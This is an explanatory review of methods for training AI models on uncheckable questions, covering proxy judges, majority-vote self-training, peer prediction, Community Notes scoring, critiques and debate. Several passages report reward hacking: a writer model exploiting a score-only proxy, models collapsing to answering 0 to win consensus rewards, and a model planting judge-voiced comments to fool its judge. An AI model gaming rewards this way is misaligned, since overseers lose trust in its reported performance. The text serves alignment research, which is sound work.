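The written comments seem to have mattered more than the scores. A proxy that learned from comments alone did as well as one that learned from both. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy to predict only the expert's scores, the story writer began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update, even though this proxy had as much data as the most successful one. But the score-only proxy also differed from the others in producing a number directly, without writing an assessment first. Writing the assessment may explain part of the other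 proxies' robustness.

The "expert" was a stronger language model (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans), not a human. Ye and Benton acknowledge that this simplifies real experts' preferences, and they ran each method only once or twice. A language model may also be easier than a person for another language model to imitate, particularly here, because Haiku and Opus come from the same company.

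The results show that a proxy can track an expert's opinion, but not that the opinion was right. "True" performance in these experiments means the expert's score, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which plans were good. If Opus 4.5 overrates plans that sound thorough, the loop will train Haiku to write plans that sound thorough, and the expert's scores won't fall to reveal the problem.

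### Is expert taste reliable enough to train on?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that experiments and mathematics correct people's judgments in the empirical sciences. In conceptual research, which for him includes philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some alignment research, people can only think and argue, and they never see the answer in time. He considers the human record at judging such work fairly weak, because disagreements are common and last a long time. But developers who want models to work as well as the best human researchers need raters who can recognize top-quality work, even if those raters don't know the truth. Philosophers often agree on which work is top-quality while disagreeing about the answers. Carlsmith still thinks the remaining disagreement is a reason for pessimism.

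Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, is more doubtful. In a remark Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says people have spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Both men are honest, and their audience still can't tell who is right, so Yudkowsky sees little hope of checking the work of AI systems that might lie. Cooper and colleagues could reply that the audience might agree on which arguments were strong without agreeing on who was right. Even if it did, ten years of carefully rated arguments might not have brought anyone closer to the answer.

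Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), expect human judgment to fail systematically on some of these tasks, such as choosing something measurable, like honesty, to stand in for properties that researchers cannot safely test directly, or deciding which lines of research deserve resources. They argue that if AI systems do this work, the results will contain undetected systematic errors, even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Carlsmith would count such judgments as conceptual. He disagrees mainly about how much of the work has to be done before AI systems can help with the rest, and less about how difficult the judgments are. He hopes that experiments alone will be nearly enough for that first stage.

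He also explains why experts might judge colleagues' arguments reliably but not models' arguments. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get things right. She has less evidence of this for a model trained to earn her approval. In Wen's experiment, raters made more errors after the models were trained on rewards that resembled their judgments, and a philosopher's ratings could become less accurate in the same way.

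Critics of Carlsmith's essay point out that a researcher can usually check a model's claim that a paper lacks a key concept, but has no similar way to check a claim that nothing is missing. Critique ratings have the same weakness, because a rater can mark an objection down for missing a flaw she knows about, but not for missing one that nobody has noticed.

Critics also question how anyone identifies the experts. Without experiments like those that refute bad theories in biology, a bad philosophical idea can survive indefinitely, and its supporters may appoint the next generation of experts. Philosophers also rarely get the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein look for before trusting an expert's intuition.

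In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith accepts that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual work, since forecasters can practise on questions that resolve soon. He still recommends training on examples and evaluations from the best human philosophers, partly because the answers to some philosophical questions may depend on how people would think them through. In ethics, for instance, an expert's considered judgment might then be part of what the developer wants the model to learn, just as a reader's taste is when the model writes a birthday poem. That would make expert ratings more appropriate as training data, but the choice of experts would also matter more, since people may still disagree however long they reflect.

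A developer could avoid relying on expert taste by training models to reason well where answers are checkable and hoping that the skill carries over. According to an essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, this approach comes about as close to the right answers as possible, although good reasoning about uncheckable questions may work differently. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that reasoning did not help models judge critiques. Their best guess was that companies had trained reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, which hints that the skill may not carry over easily.

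Current evidence supports a limited use of expert ratings. Cooper's raters found it easier to discern differences near 0 and 1 than in the middle of the scale, and the trained judge improved most at recognizing very weak critiques. A developer could therefore rely on such a judge more for filtering out bad arguments than for choosing between two good ones.

Carlsmith suggests an experiment that could measure some of the errors that experts share. Researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people can catch them with help from AI systems. If the participants were the experts whose ratings train the judge, the experiment would also show how often they all miss the same mistake. It could only include mistakes that somebody already knows how to make on purpose.

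## Scoring opinions against other opinions

A developer who can never check an opinion against an outcome can still compare it with other opinions about the same thing. She could reward a rater for agreeing with the majority, or a model for giving its own most common answer. More careful methods reward an answer for what it reveals about other people's answers, so repeating the popular view is no longer the easiest way to score well.

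### Rewarding the most common answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without using the solutions. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if its result was the most common of the 32 and 0 otherwise. At first, the model improved on new problems about as fast as a copy trained on the correct solutions. On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that copy eventually reached, then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same result for almost every problem, which guaranteed that its answers would agree.

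*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 as the maximum speed of a wheel. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward both times.

Well before a model reaches this point, the reward makes it more likely to give the answer it already gives most often. In the introduction to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this effect on a single question. With a penalty weight τ, fully optimizing the reward multiplies the odds of the most common answer by exp(1/τ). Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. With τ = 1, the wrong answer's share rises to 73%. If the developer repeats the process twice, starting each time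 from the newly trained model, that share rises to 88% and then 95%, and the correct answer's share falls to 4%.

This calculation assumes that the most common answer stays the same throughout. When two answers start close together and the model samples only a few at a time, chance can determine which one takes over. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a question with two close leaders and groups of eight samples, and the answer that began in second place won 30% of the time. In their training runs on multiple-choice questions, they counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95%. The winning answer did not change on any of the 1,792 decided questions they kept training on.

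Researchers have improved the voting, but it still depends on the model's own answers. *CoRE* (2026) reports gains of up to 7.5 points over plain voting when the vote is divided, and none beyond random variation when the majority is reliable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that consensus does not independently guarantee correctness. In *CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model sets problems and another solves them, earning rewards for matching its own majority answer. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points on average. But the method also uses an outside check, because the model that sets the problems earns a higher reward when the solver's accuracy rises on a fixed set of test questions.

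### When wrong votes cancel out

A wrong majority does less damage than the single-question calculation suggests, because a developer trains on many questions at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at ordinary batch sizes a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions in the batch account for the rest. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the correct labels push in a shared direction and add up.

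To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed a share of the correct labels at random, or the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. They then estimated how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of the update from correct labels. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative value means the update points partly the opposite way.

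| Share of labels reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

For majority votes the figure was about 1 on all five models they tested (values above 1 are sampling error), so on mathematics problems the errors behaved like random ones. He and colleagues found a compatible result when they trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all its majority answers were wrong. The model never learned to solve those problems, but it improved on others.

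Correct labels still produced a better model than voting did. On a standard set of 500 problems, majority accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct solutions, after only 20 steps. Wilson and colleagues do not fully explain this gap, and they trained just one model.

They expect voting to fail when the same error recurs across questions, as common misconceptions do. Sycophancy looks like such an error. A model that takes the writer's side in one family quarrel will probably do so in the next, so each wrong majority would push it in the same direction, much as the length rule did.

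### Peer prediction

Paying human raters to agree creates a similar problem, because a rater who notices something unusual can lose money by reporting it. Suppose 80% of proofs are sound, and each rater judges a sound proof sound 90% of the time and a flawed one sound 40% of the time. A rater who judges a proof flawed should still expect a 60% chance that the next rater will judge it sound. If she earns a dollar for matching the next rater, she will earn more on average by saying "sound".

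Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction as a remedy. The developer turns a rater's report into a forecast of what another rater will say, and pays her according to the forecast's accuracy under a proper scoring rule. For example, if she reports "flawed", the forecast is a 60% chance that the other rater will say "sound", and if she reports "sound", it is 85%. A rater who has found a flaw believes the true chance is 60%, so she expects a Brier score of 0.24 if she reports the flaw and about 0.30 if she lies. Lower scores are better, so she should tell the truth even though she thinks the other rater will probably disagree.

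The developer has to know all the probabilities in this example, and the raters have to share them. The method also assumes that the other rater is honest. If everybody says "sound" without reading the proof, the forecast is always 85% and always close, so raters score about 0.02, compared with an average of 0.15 for honest raters (lower is better). Raters can therefore do much better by coordinating on an uninformative answer than by being honest, and nobody gains by being the only one to read the proof.

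### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum removes the need for the developer to know the probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people collectively predicted. A respondent r who gives answer k scores

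$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_j x_j\ln\frac{y_j^{\,r}}{x_j}$$

where x_j is the share of people who gave answer j, y_j^r is the respondent's own prediction of that share, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k. The first term rewards a surprisingly common answer. The second, with a positive weight α, rewards accurate predictions and is zero when a prediction is exactly right.

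The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the proof example, a rater who sees a flaw expects 40% of the others to see one, while a rater who doesn't expects only 15%. The rater who sees the flaw therefore expects "flawed" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the group predicts, even though she expects most people to say "sound".

This requires respondents to start from the same beliefs about the population and update them correctly. It also requires enough respondents that one person's answer does not affect the averages. Respondents gain less by coordinating than in the earlier method. When α is 1, all their scores add up to zero whatever they say, so they cannot raise their average score by agreeing on an answer beforehand. They must still trust the formula, which few people could check for themselves. Lehmann (2024) reviews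 the many mechanisms that followed Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The truth serum pays people to be honest. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions, what people answer and how they expect others to answer, to find the correct answer. It chooses the answer that is more popular than people predict. Suppose 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but people on average expect 75% to say so. "No" gets 35% of the vote against an expected 25%, so the rule selects "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

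The result follows from how people predict each other's answers. Suppose 85% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, while 65% do given that it isn't. People who are unsure which is true will expect a share between the two. The average prediction is then higher than 65%, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted. If Philadelphia were the capital, 85% would say yes, which is more than predicted. The majority says yes in both cases, but comparing the vote with the average prediction shows which case is true.

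According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across tests on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. It made 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. Prelec and colleagues think the rule also suits questions of artistic merit and legal or historical disputes, but these may have no known answer to test it against.

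Carlsmith's critics asked how anyone can identify the experts in philosophy. The rule partly avoids this problem because, as Seung told PsyPost, it assumes only that somebody has specialized knowledge, not who. But the people with that knowledge also need to know how rare it is. Suppose the 73 raters who preferred the introduction's polished proof expect 80% of raters to do the same. If the 27 who saw the error expect 70% to miss it, the average prediction is about 77%. The polished proof's actual share, 73%, is lower than that, so the rule correctly selects the other proof. If the 27 think the error is obvious and expect only 10% to miss it, the average prediction falls to 61%, which makes the polished proof surprisingly popular, and the rule selects it.

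In the inheritance quarrel, none of the raters knows what the sister did, so there is no informed minority to find. The vote may still differ from what raters predicted, but the difference would show only how well they know each other's sympathies.

The rule has done less well with language models than with people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) compares ways of combining answers from eight models and describes the surprisingly popular rule as theoretically weaker than a majority vote in its setting. The paper's own methods, which also use how the models' answers relate to one another, were the most accurate for every combination of models it tried.

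### Forecasting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring for forecasting questions that will never resolve. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and her score depends on how close she gets. If she thinks the other group is well informed and doing its best, her best guess about its median is usually her best guess about the event. On questions that did resolve, forecasters were about as accurate under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring. The researchers also used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, although no one could observe the effects of policies that weren't chosen.

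A developer could use the method now for the flood barrier, even though it may take forty years to find out whether the barrier works. The method works less well for a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't. Suppose the published evidence suggests a 10% chance that the barrier fails, but she has found a fault in the drawings and puts the chance at 30%. If she expects the other group to miss the fault, she gets the best score by answering 10% instead of her own estimate. The test on questions that resolved may not reveal this weakness, because forecasters who mostly read the same news have little private information to withhold.

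### Agreement between people who usually disagree

On contested social claims, a majority may only show which side has more raters. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social media platform X, tries to correct for this. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The system predicts each rating as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

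where μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful and i_u is how generous rater u is. The product f_u f_n is large when the rater's position matches the note's slant. What remains is i_n, the note's helpfulness after allowing for all of these. The system learns the positions from the ratings, without asking people about their politics. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and classes it as unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower.

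In an invented example, 80 of 100 raters are on one side of a dispute, at position +1, and 20 are on the other, at −1. All are equally generous, and μ is 0.2:

| | Larger side rates it helpful | Smaller side rates it helpful | All raters | Helpfulness, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.30 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 |

Note A wins the popular vote, but X would show only note B. (The real system also pulls these estimates towards zero, and pulls i_n harder than the slant, so it attributes ratings to the raters' positions where it can.) *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes using the same formula with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to find statements both groups would agree with.

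Much of the recent research on the system measures how people rate notes, not whether the notes are true. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes a version that predicts the following week's ratings with a 28% lower median error. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) treats i_n as a measure of perceived helpfulness. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on accuracy. They checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines for the medical journal *JAMA* and judged about 97% of them accurate. Vaccines are a favourable case because a rater can follow a link to a trial or an official record.

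The rule protects against errors that only one side makes. If both sides believe the same false claim, a note repeating it can score as well as note B. If one side rejects a true claim, X may never show a note that makes it. The rule also accounts for only one division between raters. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X places every rater on a single line to avoid fitting the data too closely. Raters from opposite ends of that line could still share a nationality or religion, and a bias that comes with it.

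### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to train language models. Several models answer the same question. A small model, which they call the expert, then estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's score is

$$\ln P(\text{first answer}\mid\text{second answer})-\ln P(\text{first answer})$$

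If seeing the second answer makes the first answer four times as likely, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. Qiu and colleagues add up the scores for every pair of answers. They argue that a model that understands a problem can help the expert predict others' mistakes, but a confused model can't help the expert predict an answer better than the model's own.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the ordinary model, one of which was told to deceive, and used the scores to build 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The questions came from a pool of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the scoring never used the correct answers. Training on these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, and worked better than asking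 a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

The experiment shows that training on the scores can undo a deliberate habit of deceiving. It doesn't show that the scores can give a model new knowledge, and the same training made little difference to models that had not first learned to deceive. Qiu and colleagues also prepared all the pairs in advance, so the model could not adapt to the score and find an equivalent of answering 0 to everything.

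A score of this kind could reward models for all giving the same uninformative answer. Suppose every model started answering 0. An expert that had not learned this habit would assign 0 a low probability until it was shown another model's 0, so each 0 would earn a high score for predicting the others. An expert that had learned the habit would already assign 0 a high probability, so the answer would earn no reward. Human raters would have to agree on an uninformative answer, but models in training can arrive at one without communicating, because it earns a higher score.

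Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best joint strategy if all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately stable when there are enough models and experts. The guarantee covers only a model that deceives alone. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four models, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A 360-million-parameter expert was harder to mislead and struggled only when three of the four models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the other answers because it cannot work out the solution itself.

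Weak experts were also better at identifying correct answers. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert, but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. When the 7-billion-parameter model acted as an ordinary judge instead, the correlation was 0.24. A developer who chose the wrong expert could therefore train a model towards wrong answers, and would need some questions with known answers to detect this.

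Models from different companies may not make independent errors, because developers train them on much of the same text. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 language models on 254 prediction-market questions. The best ways of combining the forecasts beat every individual model, but the models remained much less accurate than the market. Those combinations also required training on questions with known outcomes. A developer who used these 15 models as the reference group for reciprocal scoring would reward forecasters for predicting a median less accurate than the market price.

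All the methods that reward honesty can also reward false reports, because raters can be sincerely wrong. The 73 raters who missed the wrong sign sincerely believe that the polished proof is correct, and both peer prediction and the truth serum would reward them for saying so. In Qiu's experiments, the correlation between score and accuracy, averaged by subject, was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 on general knowledge. On general knowledge, then, the answers that best predicted other models' answers tended to come from the models that were more often wrong.

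## Whether such feedback can correct wrong answers

However developers find good raters, they can use the raters' judgments to correct a model in the same simple way. They sample two answers to a question, ask a rater which is better, and train the model towards the rater's choice. The rater doesn't have to supply the right answer, so this method might correct a model that knows more than the rater does, but it might also make the model worse.

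### The condition for correction

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability a. Two independently sampled answers are both right with probability a², and exactly one is right with probability 2a(1 − a). The rater's choice affects accuracy only in the second case. If she then picks the right answer with probability d, the chosen answer is right with probability

$$a^2+2a(1-a)d \;=\; a+a(1-a)(2d-1)$$

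Selection therefore raises accuracy if d is above 0.5 and lowers it if d is below 0.5. For a model that is right 80% of the time, accuracy after selection is 86.4% when d is 0.7, 80% when d is 0.5, and 76.8% when d is 0.4.

A rater who could solve only 30% of the problems herself can still improve a model that solves 80%, as long as she picks its right answers over its wrong ones more than half the time. For example, a reader who couldn't have written a proof may notice that it skips a case. But an expert who could solve 90% of the problems can make the model worse if she would make the same mistakes it does.

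The formula also assumes that the model has the same chance of being right on every question. Suppose it is always right on 70% of questions, always wrong on 10%, and right half the time on the remaining 20%. Its average is still 80%, but only the last group can produce a pair with one right and one wrong answer. A rater with a d of 0.7 then raises accuracy to 82% instead of 86.4%. If the model is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, even a perfect rater can't help, because both answers to each of the remaining questions are wrong. The developer would need correct answers from another source, such as a different model or a person who can write them.

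### Measuring d on the model's own mistakes

A rater's d depends on which wrong answers she sees. She may reject an unfinished proof nine times out of ten and still prefer a polished proof with a wrong sign to a correct one.

In an invented example, a model gives correct answers 80% of the time, obvious errors 12% of the time and plausible errors 8% of the time. The rater picks the correct answer over an obvious error 90% of the time, but over a plausible error only 40% of the time. When she sees one error of each kind, she picks the plausible one 93% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies. After each round, the developer trains the model to reproduce the mix of answers that the rater chose:

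| Round of training | Correct | Obvious errors | Plausible errors | Rater's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 86.4% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 87.1% | 0.8% | 12.2% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 85.5% | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 83.1% | under 0.1% | 16.8% | 0.40 |

The rater's skill doesn't change during training, but her d falls because training removes the errors she can see and leaves the ones she can't. A developer who measured d only before training and assumed it would stay at 0.7 would expect about 96% accuracy after four rounds. Wen's experiment, in which raters approved more wrong answers after training than before, is consistent with such a fall.

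To measure d properly, a developer needs pairs of answers from the model she is training, with one right and one wrong in each pair. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built such a test for reward models and for language models acting as judges. They had each of four models answer questions from five benchmarks 32 times, checked the answers automatically, and paired right answers with wrong ones from the same model. These are three of the results, each the share of pairs in which the right answer won:

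| Questions | Athene-RM-70B | Claude 3.5, as a judge | InternLM2-7B-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Python programs | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Following instructions | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Average of the five | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Athene had the highest mean in the study. On graduate-level science, every reward model and judge except a simple baseline scored between 0.53 and 0.63, so selecting with any of them would have improved answers only slowly. InternLM scored 0.44 on Python programs, so selecting with it would have lowered an accuracy of 80% to about 78%.

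These scores are two years old, and they describe reward models rather than people. They also leave out errors shared by all of a model's answers, because Frick and colleagues dropped every question on which all 32 answers were wrong. A developer therefore needs to know both d and how often a model's answers are all wrong.

Frick and colleagues also trained nine versions of a Llama model, each with a different reward model, and let users of Chatbot Arena compare them. A reward model's accuracy in predicting people's preferences was a better predictor of the resulting model's popularity than its accuracy in recognizing correct answers. So a developer who chooses reward models by how much users like the result may not be choosing ones with a high d.

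Judges trained on older models' answers can be less accurate when judging newer models' answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, then tested them on pairs from newer models, which solved 42–50%. All nine combinations of judge and training method were less accurate on the newer pairs, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers did better on them, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

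Unfamiliar answers seem to be a problem for judges, apart from any subtler mistakes that stronger models may make. In eight of the nine combinations, judges trained on the newer models' answers did worse on the older models' answers, which ought to contain cruder errors. The judge trained on Cooper's ratings of conceptual arguments could likewise do worse on unfamiliar arguments.

The obvious remedy is to train the judge on answers from the model it will score. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, did this with verifiable rewards and then used the judge's comparisons to train the model. Their judge provided better rewards than both a larger model that was only given instructions and judges trained on other models' answers. But training the judge requires questions with known answers, so on questions whose answers nobody can check, a developer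 has to hope that the judge's skill carries over.

### Experts who edit a model's answers

An expert who doesn't like either answer can write a better one, which avoids the problem of shared errors. OpenAI tried this with physicians in *HealthBench* (May 2025), a test that scores responses in medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. The physicians tried to improve on answers from OpenAI's models. They succeeded with answers from the September 2024 models, but not with answers from the April 2025 models.

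Editing can make a model's answers worse if most of them are already right. Suppose an expert fixes 60% of the wrong answers she receives and spoils 5% of the right ones. Her edits raise the accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time to 88%, but lower that of a model that is right 95% of the time to about 93%, because she has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. A rater who only chooses between two answers and has a d above 0.5 never lowers the average accuracy. This might explain why the physicians' edits stopped helping, although medical answers are rarely just right or wrong.

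*HealthBench* didn't measure d, so physicians who could no longer improve an answer might still have been good at choosing between two. The scoring may also have put them at a disadvantage, because an answer earns points for each criterion it meets, and a physician who cut a long reply down to what the patient needed could lose points. For training, it would be more useful to know how often the physicians removed a real error and how often they introduced one.

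### Critiques written by models

A rater who can't find an error by herself may recognize it once somebody points it out. The developer can therefore have a model write a critique of each answer and show it to the rater before she decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code that models had written, but that the critics also reported flaws that weren't there.

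Invented errors can cancel the benefit of critiques. Suppose a rater's d is 0.4 without help, and a critic reviews both answers in each pair. The critic finds the real error in 70% of wrong answers and makes up a convincing error in 20% of right ones. If the critic reports an error in only one answer, the rater rejects that answer. Otherwise she chooses as before. Her d rises to 0.71. If the critic instead makes up convincing errors in 60% of right answers, her d is about 0.50, and the critiques no longer help her improve the model.

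Elasky and colleagues tested whether critiques help weaker models judge stronger ones. A strong model solved a problem, and a second copy of it wrote a critique stating whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then read everything and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge read only what the first copy had written. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids.

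They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had checked the solution itself:

| Strong model / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
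|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero. Where critiques helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This helps training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

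Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them. Both conditions failed in each of the last two rows of the table, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairs of models are also too few to establish a general rule, and the three successful pairs were the most capable.

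A single critique was enough in the successful pairs, where adding a round of rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second advocate didn't produce the same gain, so the benefit there didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

In the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge mostly adopted the critic's verdict. That works well if the critic is honest, and nothing in this experiment rewarded dishonesty. When the critic made mistakes, it mainly approved wrong solutions rather than inventing flaws. A critic rewarded for winning could behave very differently.

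### Debate in front of people

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each model can win by exposing the other's errors. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, the judge may be able to reach a verdict she couldn't have reached alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 507 people (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. For example, participants might have to say whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only explored the idea. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general subject,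 such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

Participants chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one of the statements, and the participant could question it.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
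| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate are significant (p = 0.028). Carro and colleagues computed the votes in the third row from choices participants had already made, rather than running a separate experiment. In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

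Every participant chose between one true and one false statement, so these percentages are estimates of d. For a model that is right 80% of the time, selection would lower accuracy to 77% with the participants' original d of 0.413 and raise it to 82% with their d after the debate. With the weighted vote, accuracy would reach 85%. Debate therefore moved these raters from below the threshold to above it. But the researchers wrote the false statements, and a model's own mistakes might be harder to expose.

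The comparison with consultancy is weaker than the table suggests. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. However, an earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), gives some support. Debate raised people's accuracy in judging the claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, and it helped those who accepted the scientific consensus about as much as those who doubted it. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of people who accepted the consensus from 63.4% to 55.9%.

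Language models were less reliable judges. When Carro and colleagues gave models the same task, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that is not quite significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The judges that started above 80% had less room to improve than the human participants, but that doesn't explain why some of them got worse.

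Discussion among model judges could also make matters worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone dissenter with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for one with the wrong answer. Discussion thus tended to suppress the kind of informed minority answer that the surprisingly popular rule is meant to recover. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, although with three judges that reversal could be due to chance.

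### Training models on debates

The models in all these experiments had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model through debate on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another criticized it, and a weaker model that stayed fixed during training, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. For example, if six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the copy that wrote it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

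| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| The weaker judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critique recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge, and about 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

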